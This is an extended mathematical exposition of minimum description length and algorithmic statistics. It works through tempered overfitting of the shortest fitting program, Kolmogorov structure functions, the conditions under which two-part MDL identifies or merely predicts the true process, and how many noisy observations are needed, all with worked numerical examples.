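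The conclusion is wrong because a forecast depends on the difference between two lengths, one for the record with a 0 added and one for the record with a 1 added. Each bit of difference doubles the odds. A ten-bit discrepancy is less than 0.2% of a 5,690-bit program, but if it affects only one continuation, it can turn odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a symbol into odds of 114 to 1 against it. A discrepancy can distort forecasts this way forever, even if it stays bounded. The forecasts become right only if the discrepancy becomes the same for both continuations.

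The mixture prevents this because each program that prints x and continues must print either 0 or 1 next, so M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x). The proof that the mixture's forecasts converge, even under noise, uses this inequality. The scores m violate it at nearly every step of a computable sequence, because the true next symbol usually scores 1 and the other symbol always scores above 0.

### Fitting noisy labels

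When the examples are independent, fitting the noise exactly does limited damage, and we can calculate how much. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, consider a learner who sees n inputs with labels of 0 or 1. A true rule, K bits long, determines the correct labels, and noise flips each one independently with probability ε. No input appears with two different labels, so some program always fits the sample perfectly. The learner picks the shortest program that reproduces every label, including the flipped ones, and then predicts the noisy labels of new inputs.

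Someone who knew the true rule would be wrong with probability ε. Manoj and Srebro prove that the expected error of the shortest program approaches

2ε(1 - ε)

as the sample grows. At ε = 0.1 that is 18%. They call this tempered overfitting. It is worse than the best possible error, which benign overfitting would reach, but better than the coin-tossing of catastrophic overfitting. A learner who instead balances errors on the sample against program length, as two-part MDL does, would approach 10%.

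The 18% arises because imitating the noise takes fewer bits than memorising it. One program that fits the sample consists of the true rule and a list of the inputs whose labels were flipped. It would do well on new inputs, since hardly any of them are on the list. But the list has to identify each of these inputs. At 30 bits per input, 1,000 flips among 10,000 examples take 30,000 bits to list.

Manoj and Srebro describe a much shorter program. It uses a long numbered family of random-looking functions, each of which returns "flip" for a tenth of all inputs and "keep" for the rest. A given function matches the entire pattern of flips in the sample with probability about 2^(-0.469n), so a family of somewhat more than 2^(0.469n) functions should contain a match. Stating the matching function's number takes about 0.469n bits, or 4,690 for this sample. They prove that a suitable family exists,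 and a short program can specify it as the first one in alphabetical order. The combined program applies the true rule and then the selected function. On new inputs, the function still flips one label in ten, independently of the real noise. The prediction is wrong when exactly one of the two flips occurs, which has probability 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18.

The learner might of course find some other program that is shorter still. An argument about information shows that it would have to behave in nearly the same way. Any program that fits the sample needs about nH(ε) bits just to reproduce the flips, where H(ε) is the entropy of a single flip. The shortest one has at most about K bits more than that. On the sample, it disagrees with the true rule in a share ε of cases. If it disagreed at a different rate, q, on new inputs, the program would carry information about which inputs had been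 in the sample, and it has little room for such information. In terms of the KL divergence between a flip with probability ε and one with probability q, Manoj and Srebro show that

KL(ε‖q) ≤ (program length - n · H(ε)) / n.

For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 0.1 if we ignore smaller terms, and the error on new inputs can be anywhere from 12% to 30%. With a million examples, the error must be between 17.1% and 18.9%.

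An extra thousand bits matter less as n grows because the inequality divides them by n. An observer of a single sequence has no similar protection, and a machine like Hutter's can lead them to make the same error repeatedly.

Manoj and Srebro also give a bound for any kind of noise, including noise that depends on the input. If some program of fixed length has an error rate of L, the shortest fitting program has a limiting error of at most 1 - 2^(-H(L)), which is below one half whenever L is below one half.

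| Error of the best program | Limiting error of the shortest fitting program, random flips | Upper limit for any kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 30% | 42.0% | 45.7% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

They do not know whether any source of data leads to an error above the middle column. The error can be lower. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses for a fifth of the inputs and free of noise for the rest. The best possible error is then 10%, and the shortest fitting program also approaches 10%, because its random guesses on the coin tosses are as good as any others.

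The short program in this proof would take impractically long to run because it searches through all possible families of functions. The result therefore does not carry over directly to learners with limited computing time. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) uses a similar argument to prove tempered overfitting for the smallest neural network that fits noisy labels. Part of the network reproduces the true rule, another part stores the label flips, and two further layers combine them. The theorem applies only when the sample is large relative to the number of inputs to the network, but small enough that it is unlikely to contain the same case twice.

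### Can one record be split into simulator and noise?

The 5,690-bit program contains the information in the simulator, so one might hope to extract that information. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide the information in a single string without assuming anything about probabilities. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, works out the consequences of his proposal.

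In this approach, a model of the string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists all its members and then halts. Given the list, specifying x by its position takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The total K(S) + log2 |S| can be less than K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts, by at most a constant. Using sets instead of probability distributions changes the lengths only by terms of order log n.

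The Kolmogorov structure function gives the size of the smallest model available at each level of complexity:

h_x(α) = the least value of log2 |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Suppose a record has 10,000 steps with exactly 1,000 flips. With almost no bits for the model, we can still describe the set of all strings of length 10,000, so h_x starts at 10,000 or less. With a little over 1,000 bits, we can describe the simulator and the set of all strings that differ from its output in exactly 1,000 places. Picking the record out of this set takes 4,684 bits. With about 5,690 bits, we can describe the set that contains only the record, and h_x falls to zero. We can shrink any set by repeatedly halving the list of its members, and each halving adds about one bit to the description.

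A set S containing x is a sufficient statistic for x if K(S) + log2 |S| is as small as K(x), up to a constant. Both the simulator's set and the set containing only x meet this condition, to within small terms that the theory ignores. The minimal sufficient statistic is the least complex set that meets it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret its complexity as the amount of meaningful information in x, and the remaining bits as noise. For example, if x is a random string followed by an equal number of zeros, the set of all strings of the same length whose second half is all zeros is sufficient, and describing it takes only a few bits beyond those needed to state the length.

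Moshe Koppel introduced a closely related quantity, sophistication, in 1987. A string x can be described by a program together with an input on which the program outputs x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program that halts on every input and gives such a description with a total length within a fixed allowance of the shortest possible. Without the halting condition, the program could always be a general interpreter whose input is the shortest program for x, so every string would have almost no sophistication. Vereshchagin and Shen explain in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) that a model must be a complete list for the same reason. If an open-ended enumeration were enough, the set of all strings with complexity up to K(x) would be a good model of any x.

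### How well a set fits

A short description is one thing and a good fit another. To measure fit, Vereshchagin and Vitányi use the randomness deficiency of x in S,

log2 |S| - K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the list S. A typical member of S has no shorter description than its position in the list, so its deficiency is close to zero. A string of 10,000 zeros has a deficiency of nearly 10,000 in the set of all strings of that length.

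Their main theorem is that, at each level of complexity α, the lowest deficiency any model can reach equals h_x(α) + α - K(x), up to terms of order log n. A set that minimizes the length of the two-part description at that level is therefore also a best-fitting set. This holds for every individual string, whether or not the true source is among the models.

The reverse is not true, because a well-fitting set can contain irrelevant detail. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a random string x and the set of all strings of the same length except y, another random string. The set fits x perfectly, but describing it requires describing y. They prove that such detail is always avoidable. If using a set makes the two-part description k bits longer than the set's misfit accounts for, another set exists that is about k bits simpler and fits at least as well.

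Some strings have no simple model that fits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that h_x can take essentially any shape the definitions allow. In the extreme case, which Vereshchagin and Shen call antistochastic, the only sufficient set is about as complex as the string itself. If such a string has 10,000 bits and a complexity of 5,690, then any 5,690 of its bits determine the rest, given a little extra information. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in an earlier paper also called *Algorithmic Statistics*, describe similar objects as rare. A random draw from a simple distribution is very unlikely to produce one, since the probability of a deficiency above c is at most 2^(-c).

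### Why the minimal statistic may not be the mechanism

Apart from small terms, the two-part length of a set S exceeds K(x) by the randomness deficiency of x in S plus K(S|x), the number of bits needed to work out S from x. The simulator's set is therefore sufficient only if the record is typical of the simulator and the set can be worked out from the record with few extra bits.

Either condition can fail. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine that 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up 0. A method that named a fair coin as the source would be correct, but they call it "surely a bad method" because nothing in the data supports that answer. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set that contains only the string of zeros. The second condition fails when a 1,000-bit simulator produces a 100-bit record. The record can't determine the simulator, and describing the record through the simulator's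 set takes at least about 900 bits more than necessary.

Even if the record is typical and long enough, the minimal sufficient statistic can leave out the simulator. Suppose the simulator emits its first 10,000 bits within an easily stated time limit, such as a billion steps. Consider the set of all strings we can get by taking what a program of at most 1,000 bits prints within this limit and flipping exactly 1,000 bits. We can list this set by running every such program up to the limit and applying every pattern of flips, so its description needs little more than a few numbers and may take 100 bits. Picking out the record takes at most about 1,000 bits for the program and 4,684 for the flips. The total is the same as before, apart from small terms, so this set is also sufficient, and it is far less complex than the simulator's set.

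| Model of the record | Bits for the set, roughly | Bits to pick out the record, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a short, fast program could print, with 1,000 flips | 100 | 5,680 |
| The simulator's output, with 1,000 flips | 1,000 | 4,680 |
| The record alone | 5,690 | 0 |

The minimal sufficient statistic therefore has a complexity of about 100 bits or less, and the 1,000 bits that identify the simulator are in the second part of the description, along with the flips. The record's sophistication is equally low, for the same reason. Vereshchagin and Shen prove a more general result. If a string has a simple model that fits it, then any simple computation that halts on every input turns it into a string that also has a simple model that fits. Here the original string is the text of the simulator together with the pattern of flips, and the computation runs the simulator up to the time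 limit.

The argument fails only if the simulator's running time exceeds every limit that can be stated briefly. Vereshchagin and Shen report Levin's explanation that strings without simple models contain a great deal of information about which programs eventually halt. An ordinary mechanism that runs in reasonable time does not produce such strings, even if it takes many bits to describe. For these mechanisms, the minimal statistic separates what can be described briefly about a whole family of simulators from everything particular to this record, including which simulator produced it.

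## Does charging separately for model and noise lead to the true process?

In two-part MDL, a flipped bit only increases the code length of the data, -log2 Q(x), and does not eliminate the simulator. Whether the procedure selects the true process P depends on how P's total code length, K(P) - log2 P(x), compares with those of the other hypotheses. P also has to be in the hypothesis class, a condition that Poland and Hutter call essential in general.

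The description of the data has to cover the whole record, not just the errors. Vitányi and Li illustrate this in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* with the example of learning English grammar from the Oxford English Dictionary. Suppose we choose the grammar that minimises its own length plus the length of a list of its mistakes. This rule would select a grammar that allows every string of letters, which is very short and makes no mistakes because all the examples are correct English. Two-part MDL avoids this absurd choice because it also counts the bits needed to encode the examples. A grammar that allows everything equally spreads its probability over all possible strings, so the examples take nearly five bits per letter. A better grammar can shorten their encoding by more than its own extra length.

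### Why any fixed rival falls behind

Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and consider a single rival, Q. Each observation x_t changes the difference between the two data costs by log2 [P(x_t)/Q(x_t)] bits. This amount is positive if P gave the observation a higher probability than Q did, and negative if P gave it a lower one. Its average under P is KL(P‖Q), by definition. By the law of large numbers, the average over a long record approaches the same value with probability one. After n observations, Q's total therefore exceeds P's by about

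n · KL(P‖Q) - (K(P) - K(Q)).

The term in brackets is the number of bits that Q saves if it is simpler than P, and it stays the same as n grows. Since the KL divergence is zero only if Q equals P, the total for every other Q eventually becomes longer than the total for P and remains longer.

For example, let P be the coin that gives a fifth of 1s, and let Q be a fair coin with a description 20 bits shorter. Each 0 raises Q's total relative to P's by 0.68 bits, and each 1 lowers it by 1.32, for an average rise of 0.28 bits per toss. This cancels Q's 20-bit advantage after about 72 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, Q's total is about 258 bits longer than P's, give or take 25. The same advantage takes longer to cancel if the wrong model is closer to the truth. In the running example, giving the right simulator a noise rate of 1/8 instead of 1/10 adds only 0.0044 bits per step on average, so it takes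 roughly 680 steps to cancel a 3-bit saving in the description.

### From one rival to infinitely many

This argument works for any finite list of rivals, because with enough data all of them fall behind. In an infinite class, each rival would still fail eventually, but by then another that better fits the longer record could have taken its place. The running example contains such a series, made up of the programs that print the record exactly at each length. Given such a program, the data need no further bits, and the total for program and data is close to P's.

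To rule this out, Poland and Hutter bound the probability that a given rival ever catches up with P. For Q's total to be as short as P's, Q(x) must be at least c times P(x), where c = 2^(K(Q) - K(P)). Consider all the strings at which this happens for the first time. None of them is the beginning of another, so the probabilities that Q gives them add up to at most 1. P gives each of them at most 1/c times as much. The probability under P that Q ever catches up is therefore at most

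2^(-(K(Q) - K(P))).

A rival 20 bits longer than P has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever catching up, however long the record gets.

By the Kraft inequality, these bounds have a finite sum over the whole class. When the probabilities of infinitely many events have a finite sum, with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. So only finitely many rivals ever have a total as short as P's, and by the law of large numbers, each of their totals eventually stays longer than P's. From some time on, two-part MDL therefore selects P, and so identifies it. The programs that print the record exactly fail for the same reason. They have to be self-delimiting, so each must mark where its list of flips ends, and in the long run these extra bits make its total longer than P's.

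According to Hutter, Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved identification for independent observations and a countable class in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation* (1991). *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (Barron and Cover, 1991) addresses how fast the estimates improve, using an index that combines description length with KL divergence. *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy* (Zhang, 2006) improved some of the classical results on this rate.

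### When the future separates two processes

Barron's 1985 Stanford thesis had already gone beyond independent observations. Poland and Hutter report that he showed two-part MDL identifies P with probability one if the processes in the class are asymptotically mutually singular. Two processes are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. For example, the long-run share of 1s is one fifth with probability 1 for the biased coin and probability 0 for the fair coin. Both coins can produce any finite record, so they are completely separated only in the limit. Mutual singularity means that the ratio Q(x)/P(x) tends to zero with probability one under P, so the total code length for Q eventually exceeds the total for P by more than any given number of bits.

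Any two different stationary, ergodic processes meet this condition. A process is stationary if the probability of a pattern is the same at all times. It is ergodic if, with probability one, the frequency of every pattern in a single endless record equals its probability.

A process with a single exception can violate the condition. Suppose that the simulator in the running example emits the same bits as a shorter program except at the first step, and that this exception takes 15 bits to describe. The rival is the shorter program with the same noise rate. P and the rival give identical probabilities from the second step on, so P can gain an advantage in fit only from the first bit. At a noise rate of 1/10, that advantage is at most log2 9, or 3.17 bits. P's total therefore stays at least 11.8 bits longer than the rival's, and two-part MDL never selects P. The observer can still predict every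 bit after the first as well with the rival as with P.

### Convergence without identification

Hutter's 2009 theorem guarantees good predictions, but not identification of P. It applies to any countable class that contains P, with code lengths for which the sum of 2^(-K(Q)) is finite. At each time, the hypothesis that two-part MDL selects is used to forecast the entire future. With probability one, the total variation distance between its forecasts and those of P converges to zero. This convergence is the stronger of the two tests of prediction.

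The theorem does not assume independence, stationarity or ergodicity, or that the data could ever identify P. Hutter argues that such assumptions often fail. A volcanic eruption or a world war can change the climate or the economy irreversibly, so one long record may not show everything that could have happened. An environment containing another learner is not stationary while that learner is still changing its behaviour.

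The proof follows the ratio Q(x)/P(x) for each hypothesis Q as the record x grows. When the data come from P, the next observation does not raise this ratio on average. Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability one.

If the limit is zero, the difference between the totals of Q and P grows without bound, so after some time two-part MDL no longer selects Q.

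If the limit is positive, the forecasts of Q approach those of P. To see why, let z be the next stretch of observations. Q gives z the probability Q(xz)/Q(x), and P gives it P(xz)/P(x). Dividing the first by the second gives

[Q(xz)/P(xz)] / [Q(x)/P(x)].

The numerator and the denominator approach the same positive limit, so the quotient approaches 1. This result covers only the observations that actually occur. To cover all possible futures, Hutter extends David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem. They showed that the forecasts of Q and P merge in total variation if every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. Hutter shows that even if Q does not meet this condition, the forecasts merge on almost every sequence for which the ratio has a positive limit.

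These steps are enough for a finite class, because eventually every hypothesis that two-part MDL can still select makes nearly the same forecasts as P.

In an infinite class, there could always be some hypothesis whose forecasts have not yet converged. Hutter handles this by listing the hypotheses in order of length and combining all those after the m-th into a single weighted average, R. Let W be the sum of 2^(-K(Q)) over the hypotheses in R. If any of them has a total as short as P's, then

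W · 2^(K(P)) · R(x)/P(x) ≥ 1.

Since R is a single distribution, the probability that this happens infinitely often is at most W · 2^(K(P)). As m grows, W shrinks to zero, so we can make this probability as small as we like. If it happens only finitely often, the selection eventually stays among the first m hypotheses, and the argument for a finite class applies.

The proof for the Bayes mixture needs only the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, because the mixture includes P with a positive weight and so gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. The proof for two-part MDL is harder because the selected hypothesis changes with the data, and the successive selections do not form a single distribution.

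Because convergence holds over the entire future, someone can train a forecaster on enough data and then use it without further learning. Hutter extends the result to regression, where the task is to predict outputs from inputs. The inputs need not follow any particular distribution, as long as future inputs do not influence past outputs. He also applies the result to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the selected hypothesis's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. But Hutter warns that always following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea, because such an agent does not explore properly.

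The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, and early forecasts can be poor. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the class gives equal weight to a fair coin, which is the true process, and a process that always produces 0. If the first toss is a 0, two-part MDL selects "always 0" and assigns probability 0 to a 1 on the next toss. The mixture would assign it 1/6. Vitányi and Li make a similar point with a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. If the probability that the coin is the 1/3 one is currently 2/3, using only the more probable hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best forecast averages over both hypotheses and gives 4/9.

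### Selections that never settle

When the ratio Q(x)/P(x) has a positive limit, the choice between Q and P depends on whether the ratio is above or below the threshold 2^(K(Q) - K(P)). The choice eventually settles if the limit differs from this threshold. If they are equal, the ratio can keep crossing the threshold forever.

Poland and Hutter construct such a case from two processes that produce almost nothing but 1s. At successive steps, the probability of a 0 is

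- under P: 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16, 1/64, 1/64, ...
- under Q: 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32, 1/32, 1/128, ...

If only 1s appear, the ratio takes the values 0.667, 0.778, 0.726, 0.750, 0.738, 0.744 and so on, alternating above and below its limit of about 0.742. Poland and Hutter allow any weights, so K(Q) - K(P) need not be a whole number, and we can set the threshold at exactly this limit. The selection then switches between P and Q at every step. Under P, an endless run of 1s has a probability of about 47%. But the switching hardly affects the forecasts, since by the eleventh step P gives a 0 a probability of 1/4,096 and Q gives it 1/2,048.

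In their other construction, the true process is a fair coin with weight 3/7, and its rival has weight 4/7. Two-part MDL therefore picks the rival when the ratio of the rival's probability for the data to the fair coin's is above 3/4. The rival changes its odds after every toss to keep the ratio near that value. The ratio starts at 1. The rival gives a first toss of 0 probability 0.3125, so a 0 lowers the ratio to 0.625, and a 1 on the next toss raises it to 0.8125. When the ratio is above 3/4, a 0 takes it just below, and when it is below, a 1 takes it just above, by margins that shrink over time. An unlucky run of tosses can leave the ratio too low to recover, but with probability at least 3/4 this never happens, and two-part MDL switches between the two hypotheses for ever.

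Two-part MDL can also settle on a wrong hypothesis even when the data contain no noise. Poland and Hutter consider a true process that always produces 0 and has a weight of 1/8, equivalent to 3 bits. The rival hypothesis gives a 1 at step t a probability of 2^(-t), whatever came before. Suppose it has the remaining weight of 7/8, or 0.19 bits. Under the rival, the first 0 takes 1 bit to encode, the second 0.42 and the third 0.19, and an endless run of 0s takes only 1.79 bits in total. Two-part MDL therefore always selects the rival, because the rival's total stays below 2 bits while the true process's total is always 3. By step 20, the rival gives a 1 a probability of less than one in a million.

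Hutter explains why identification can't, in general, be saved by grouping processes that no amount of data can separate and asking only for the right group. Two processes may share a future only if the data begin with a 1, so whether they belong together depends on the data.

Endless switching is harmless as long as each forecast comes from a single hypothesis. Poland and Hutter describe a method that can use two. It divides the probability that the newly selected hypothesis gives to the longer record by the probability that the previously selected one gave to the shorter record. In their example, the truth is a fair coin with a weight of 2/3. The rival, with a weight of 1/3, always starts with a 1 and then behaves like a fair coin. After an initial 1, the rival gives the record twice the probability that the truth does. This exactly offsets its lower weight, so the two stay tied. If the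 tie-breaking rule alternates between them, the forecast probability for each symbol alternates between 1 and 1/4, although both hypotheses correctly give 1/2.

### When the selection does settle

Poland and Hutter first show that it is enough to look at pairs. If the choice between any two hypotheses in the class settles with probability one, so does the choice from the whole class. They then give two conditions that together guarantee this for every countable class whose members all meet them:

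- the observations are independent, though their probabilities may change from step to step;
- at every step, each symbol has either probability zero or a probability above some fixed positive minimum.

Both conditions hold for deterministic processes, repeated tosses of one coin, and a process that alternates between tosses of a fair coin and the binary digits of π.

The proof uses the fact that endless switching between two hypotheses requires their ratio to converge to one exact value. If independent observations keep adding random amounts to the logarithm of the ratio, the ratio has zero probability of converging to that value. If the observations stop changing the ratio, the two hypotheses make the same predictions from then on.

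Both conditions matter. The probability of a 0 shrinks towards zero in the example with almost nothing but 1s, and the rival's odds depend on earlier tosses in the fair-coin example. Poland and Hutter say it would be enough for independent observations to recur every so often, but they do not know how to remove the independence requirement entirely.

The noisy simulators in the running example satisfy both conditions, because the flips are independent and neither symbol ever has a probability below ε. When the class pairs every simulator with every noise rate that is a fraction below one half, two-part MDL eventually settles on one member, with probability one. That member has the right noise rate, and its clean sequence differs from the simulator's at only finitely many steps. Any other member would predict worse than P at infinitely many steps and be ruled out. The selected member may therefore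 omit or add a few exceptions, but from some point on it gives the same forecasts as P.

### When the record itself is untypical

All these guarantees hold with probability one or close to it, which leaves room for records on which they fail. Vitányi and Li describe these records individually. They study a version of two-part coding that they call ideal MDL, which minimises

K(Q) + K(x|Q),

where K(x|Q) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given Q. The usual cost, -log2 Q(x), uses only the probabilities that Q assigns, whereas K(x|Q) takes advantage of any regularity in the data. If a supposedly fair coin comes up heads 1,000 times in a row, the usual cost is 1,000 bits. K(x|Q) is only about 17 bits plus a constant, because a short program can print 1,000 heads without using the hypothesis at all. Ideal MDL then has no reason to prefer a hypothesis under which heads are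 certain, since the data cost about the same either way.

The two costs agree if the data are random relative to the hypothesis. This means that, up to a constant, no program given Q can print x in fewer than -log2 Q(x) bits. Vitányi and Li add a matching condition on the hypothesis. Suppose that an observer has a prior, w, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Q is random relative to this prior if its shortest description takes at least -log2 w(Q) bits. When both conditions hold, so does what they call the Fundamental Inequality:

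K(x|Q) + K(Q) - α ≤ -log2 Q(x) - log2 w(Q) ≤ K(x|Q) + K(Q).

Here α is the number of bits needed to describe the distribution Q and the prior. The middle expression is smallest for the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. If α is small and both choices meet the two conditions, choosing that hypothesis gives roughly the same result as choosing the shortest description. For the 1,000-bit simulator, α is at least about 1,000, so the inequality allows a large discrepancy.

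A prior can violate the condition on hypotheses. Suppose each 1,000-bit string labels one hypothesis and the prior gives all the hypotheses equal probability. Each hypothesis then has a code length of 1,000 bits under the prior, but the one labelled with 1,000 zeros can be described in about 17 bits plus a constant. Selecting by description length therefore favors it by nearly 1,000 bits, which the prior does not justify. A label generated by fair coin tosses almost never has such a short description. If the prior is proportional to 2^(-K(Q)), as it is in two-part MDL with shortest programs, every hypothesis meets the condition, and only the data can be atypical.

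Data that come from P are rarely untypical of it, because the Kraft inequality makes descriptions much shorter than -log2 P(x) improbable. When the data are untypical, as when a fair coin comes up heads every time, MDL does not select the true model. It can also select the wrong model when the data contain no errors. Vitányi and Li consider n points in the plane, all but one of which lie on a parabola, with d bits for each number. The parabola takes 3d bits and the remaining point 2d, while a curve of degree n - 1 through all the points takes nd bits. With ten points and 20 bits per number, the parabola and the remaining point take 100 bits and the exact curve takes 200. MDL therefore selects the parabola and treats the tenth point as an error, even if the exact curve is the true one and the measurements are perfect.

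## How many noisy observations does it take?

Two-part MDL can select a rival to the true process, P, because the rival is simpler or because it happens to fit the noise. The number of observations needed to correct this is easy to calculate for a single simpler rival, but harder for a class of rivals, because some of them may fit by luck.

### A single simpler rival

A simpler rival Q loses its lead of K(P) - K(Q) bits at an average rate of KL(P‖Q) bits per observation, so P overtakes it after about

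(K(P) - K(Q)) / KL(P‖Q)

observations. A more complex process has a larger lead to make up. More noise makes the rival's forecasts harder to tell from the true ones, so each observation reduces the lead by less.

In the running example, the simplest rival is a fair coin, whose description is only a few bits long. If we ignore those bits, it is 1,000 bits shorter than P's description. The coin's code uses one bit per step. At a noise rate of 10%, P's code uses 0.469 bits, so P gains 0.531 bits per step and overtakes the coin after about 1,880 steps. At 40%, P gains only 0.029 bits per step and needs about 34,400 steps. Chance variation in the noise typically shifts these crossing points by about 80 steps in the first case and 1,800 in the second.

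When the noise rate ε is close to one half, the gain per step is about 2.9 · (1/2 - ε)^2 bits, so halving the distance to one half quadruples the number of steps needed. About 138,000 steps are needed at 45% noise and 3.5 million at 49%.

Now suppose that the rival is another simulator with the same noise rate. It loses nothing on the steps where the two simulators emit the same bit. Where they emit different bits, it loses

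(1 - 2ε) · log2((1 - ε)/ε)

bits on average, which is 2.54 bits at 10% noise and 0.12 at 40%. If the two disagree on half the steps, the rival loses 1.27 bits per step at 10% noise. That is more than the fair coin loses, because the rival makes confident forecasts that are often wrong. If it is 100 bits shorter than P, its lead lasts about 79 steps. If it disagrees on only one step in a hundred, its lead lasts about 3,940.

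### All rivals at once

There may be nearly 2^1000 simulators of about the same length as the true one, and some of them could match a short record by luck. The argument for identification in the previous section limits the probability that a longer rival ever catches up, but that limit does not shrink as the record grows. A small change to the selection rule gives one that does. Instead of charging for the hypothesis once, we charge for it twice, and choose the Q that minimises

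2K(Q) - log2 Q(x).

The calculation uses the overlap between P and Q for one observation, which is the sum of √(P(z) · Q(z)) over all possible observations z. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are the same, and 0 if no observation is possible under both. When observations are independent, the overlap for a whole record is the product of the overlaps for its observations.

Q's total is no longer than P's if 2K(Q) - log2 Q(x) ≤ 2K(P) - log2 P(x). Rearranging this gives

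√(Q(x)/P(x)) ≥ 2^(K(Q) - K(P)).

To average the left side over records from P, we multiply it by P(x) and sum over x. This gives the sum of √(P(x) · Q(x)), which is the overlap for the whole record. Let ρ be the largest overlap per observation between P and any rival we want to exclude. The average is then at most ρ^n. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c. The probability that Q ties with P or beats it is therefore at most

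2^(K(P) - K(Q)) · ρ^n.

By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 2^K(P) · ρ^n over all the rivals. Writing K for K(P), this is at most δ if

n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (-ln ρ).

The same result follows from a more general inequality by Zhang for independent observations. The numerator is the same as in the noise-free case. Without noise, a rule that mislabels a share r of independent examples has an overlap of 1 - r with the truth. Since -ln(1 - r) is at least r, the new formula in that case never requires more examples than the earlier one. It takes about 174,000 examples with 10% noise, and 69,776 without noise, to exclude every rule that disagrees with the true one on at least 1% of randomly drawn inputs.

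For two simulators with the same noise rate ε, the overlap is 1 on steps where they agree and 2√(ε(1 - ε)) on steps where they disagree, which is 0.6 at 10% noise and 0.98 at 40%. Since the overlap varies from step to step, ρ is its geometric mean. If every rival disagrees with the true simulator on at least half the steps, then at 10% noise ρ is at most √0.6, or about 0.775, and -ln ρ is at least 0.255. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 697.8, so about 2,730 observations are enough.

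| Noise rate | P overtakes the fair coin, hypothesis charged once | Excludes rivals that disagree on half the steps, charged twice | Excludes rivals that disagree on 1 step in 100, charged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,880 | 2,730 | 137,000 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 6,250 | 313,000 |
| 30% | 8,420 | 16,000 | 800,000 |
| 40% | 34,400 | 68,400 | 3.4 million |
| 45% | 138,000 | 278,000 | 13.9 million |

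The last two columns assume that the rivals have the right noise rate. If they can have any noise rate, the hardest to exclude among those that disagree on half the steps is a fair coin, with a noise rate of one half. At 10% noise, its overlap with P is 0.894, and the required number of observations rises from 2,730 to about 6,250. At 40% noise, the number rises from 68,400 to about 137,000.

No other method could do much better. A bit that noise flips with probability ε carries at most 1 - H(ε) bits of information about the simulator, where H(ε) is the entropy of a single flip. If the simulator were picked uniformly at random from 2^1000 candidates, an observer would need about 1,000 bits to identify it, and so about 1,880 steps at 10% noise. The figure of 2,730 is less than 1.5 times this minimum.

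The formula guarantees only that the selected hypothesis is close to P. In a rich class, some rivals disagree with the true simulator so rarely that ρ is arbitrarily close to 1, so no fixed number of observations excludes them all. The guarantee also applies to a single record length. Extending it to all later lengths adds six observations to the 2,730 and about 1,030 to the 137,000, as long as the rivals keep disagreeing at the same rate.

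### Why charge twice?

When we count the hypothesis once, as usual, the 5,690-bit program that exactly prints a 10,000-step record with 10% noise has nearly the same total as P, which uses 1,000 bits for the hypothesis and 4,690 for the data. If we count the hypothesis twice, the totals become 11,380 bits for the program that prints the record and 6,690 for P, because noise stored in the hypothesis now counts twice as much as noise encoded as data.

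The same thing happens with less extreme rivals. Under the usual length penalty, a rival program j bits longer than P scores at least as well as P with probability at most 2^(-j), but the number of rivals may almost double with each extra bit. Longer rivals can therefore add almost as much to the total risk as shorter ones. Doubling the penalty lowers the bound for each rival to 2^(-2j), which shrinks much faster than the number of rivals can grow.

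Poland and Hutter give the general condition, which they credit to Barron and Cover. If w_Q is the weight of hypothesis Q, the class has light tails when, for some α below 1, the sum of w_Q^α over all hypotheses is at most 1. The usual weights are 2^(-K(Q)), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program for Q. They fail this condition when the class contains a computable infinite list of hypotheses. A program can specify the i-th hypothesis on the list in little more than log2 i bits, so the sum of w_Q^α is infinite for every α below 1. Doubling K(Q) in the exponent changes the weights to 2^(-2K(Q)). These satisfy the condition with α = 1/2, because the sum becomes that of 2^(-K(Q)), which is at most 1 by the Kraft inequality.

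According to Poland and Hutter, Jonathan Li and Zhang proved that, under the light-tails condition, the error shrinks rapidly for independent, identically distributed observations.

Any extra penalty on description length meets the condition, but a small one gives a weaker guarantee. If we add 10% to the description length instead of doubling it, the same calculation gives about 9,190 observations instead of 2,730. The penalty also keeps a simple competing model ahead for longer. With doubling, P needs about 3,770 steps to overtake the fair coin, twice as many as without the penalty.

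### When an approximation is better

Until there are enough data for P, an approximation may give the shortest total. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, measure this with an index of resolvability, which their published correction gives as

R_n(P) = min over Q of [K(Q)/n + KL(P‖Q)].

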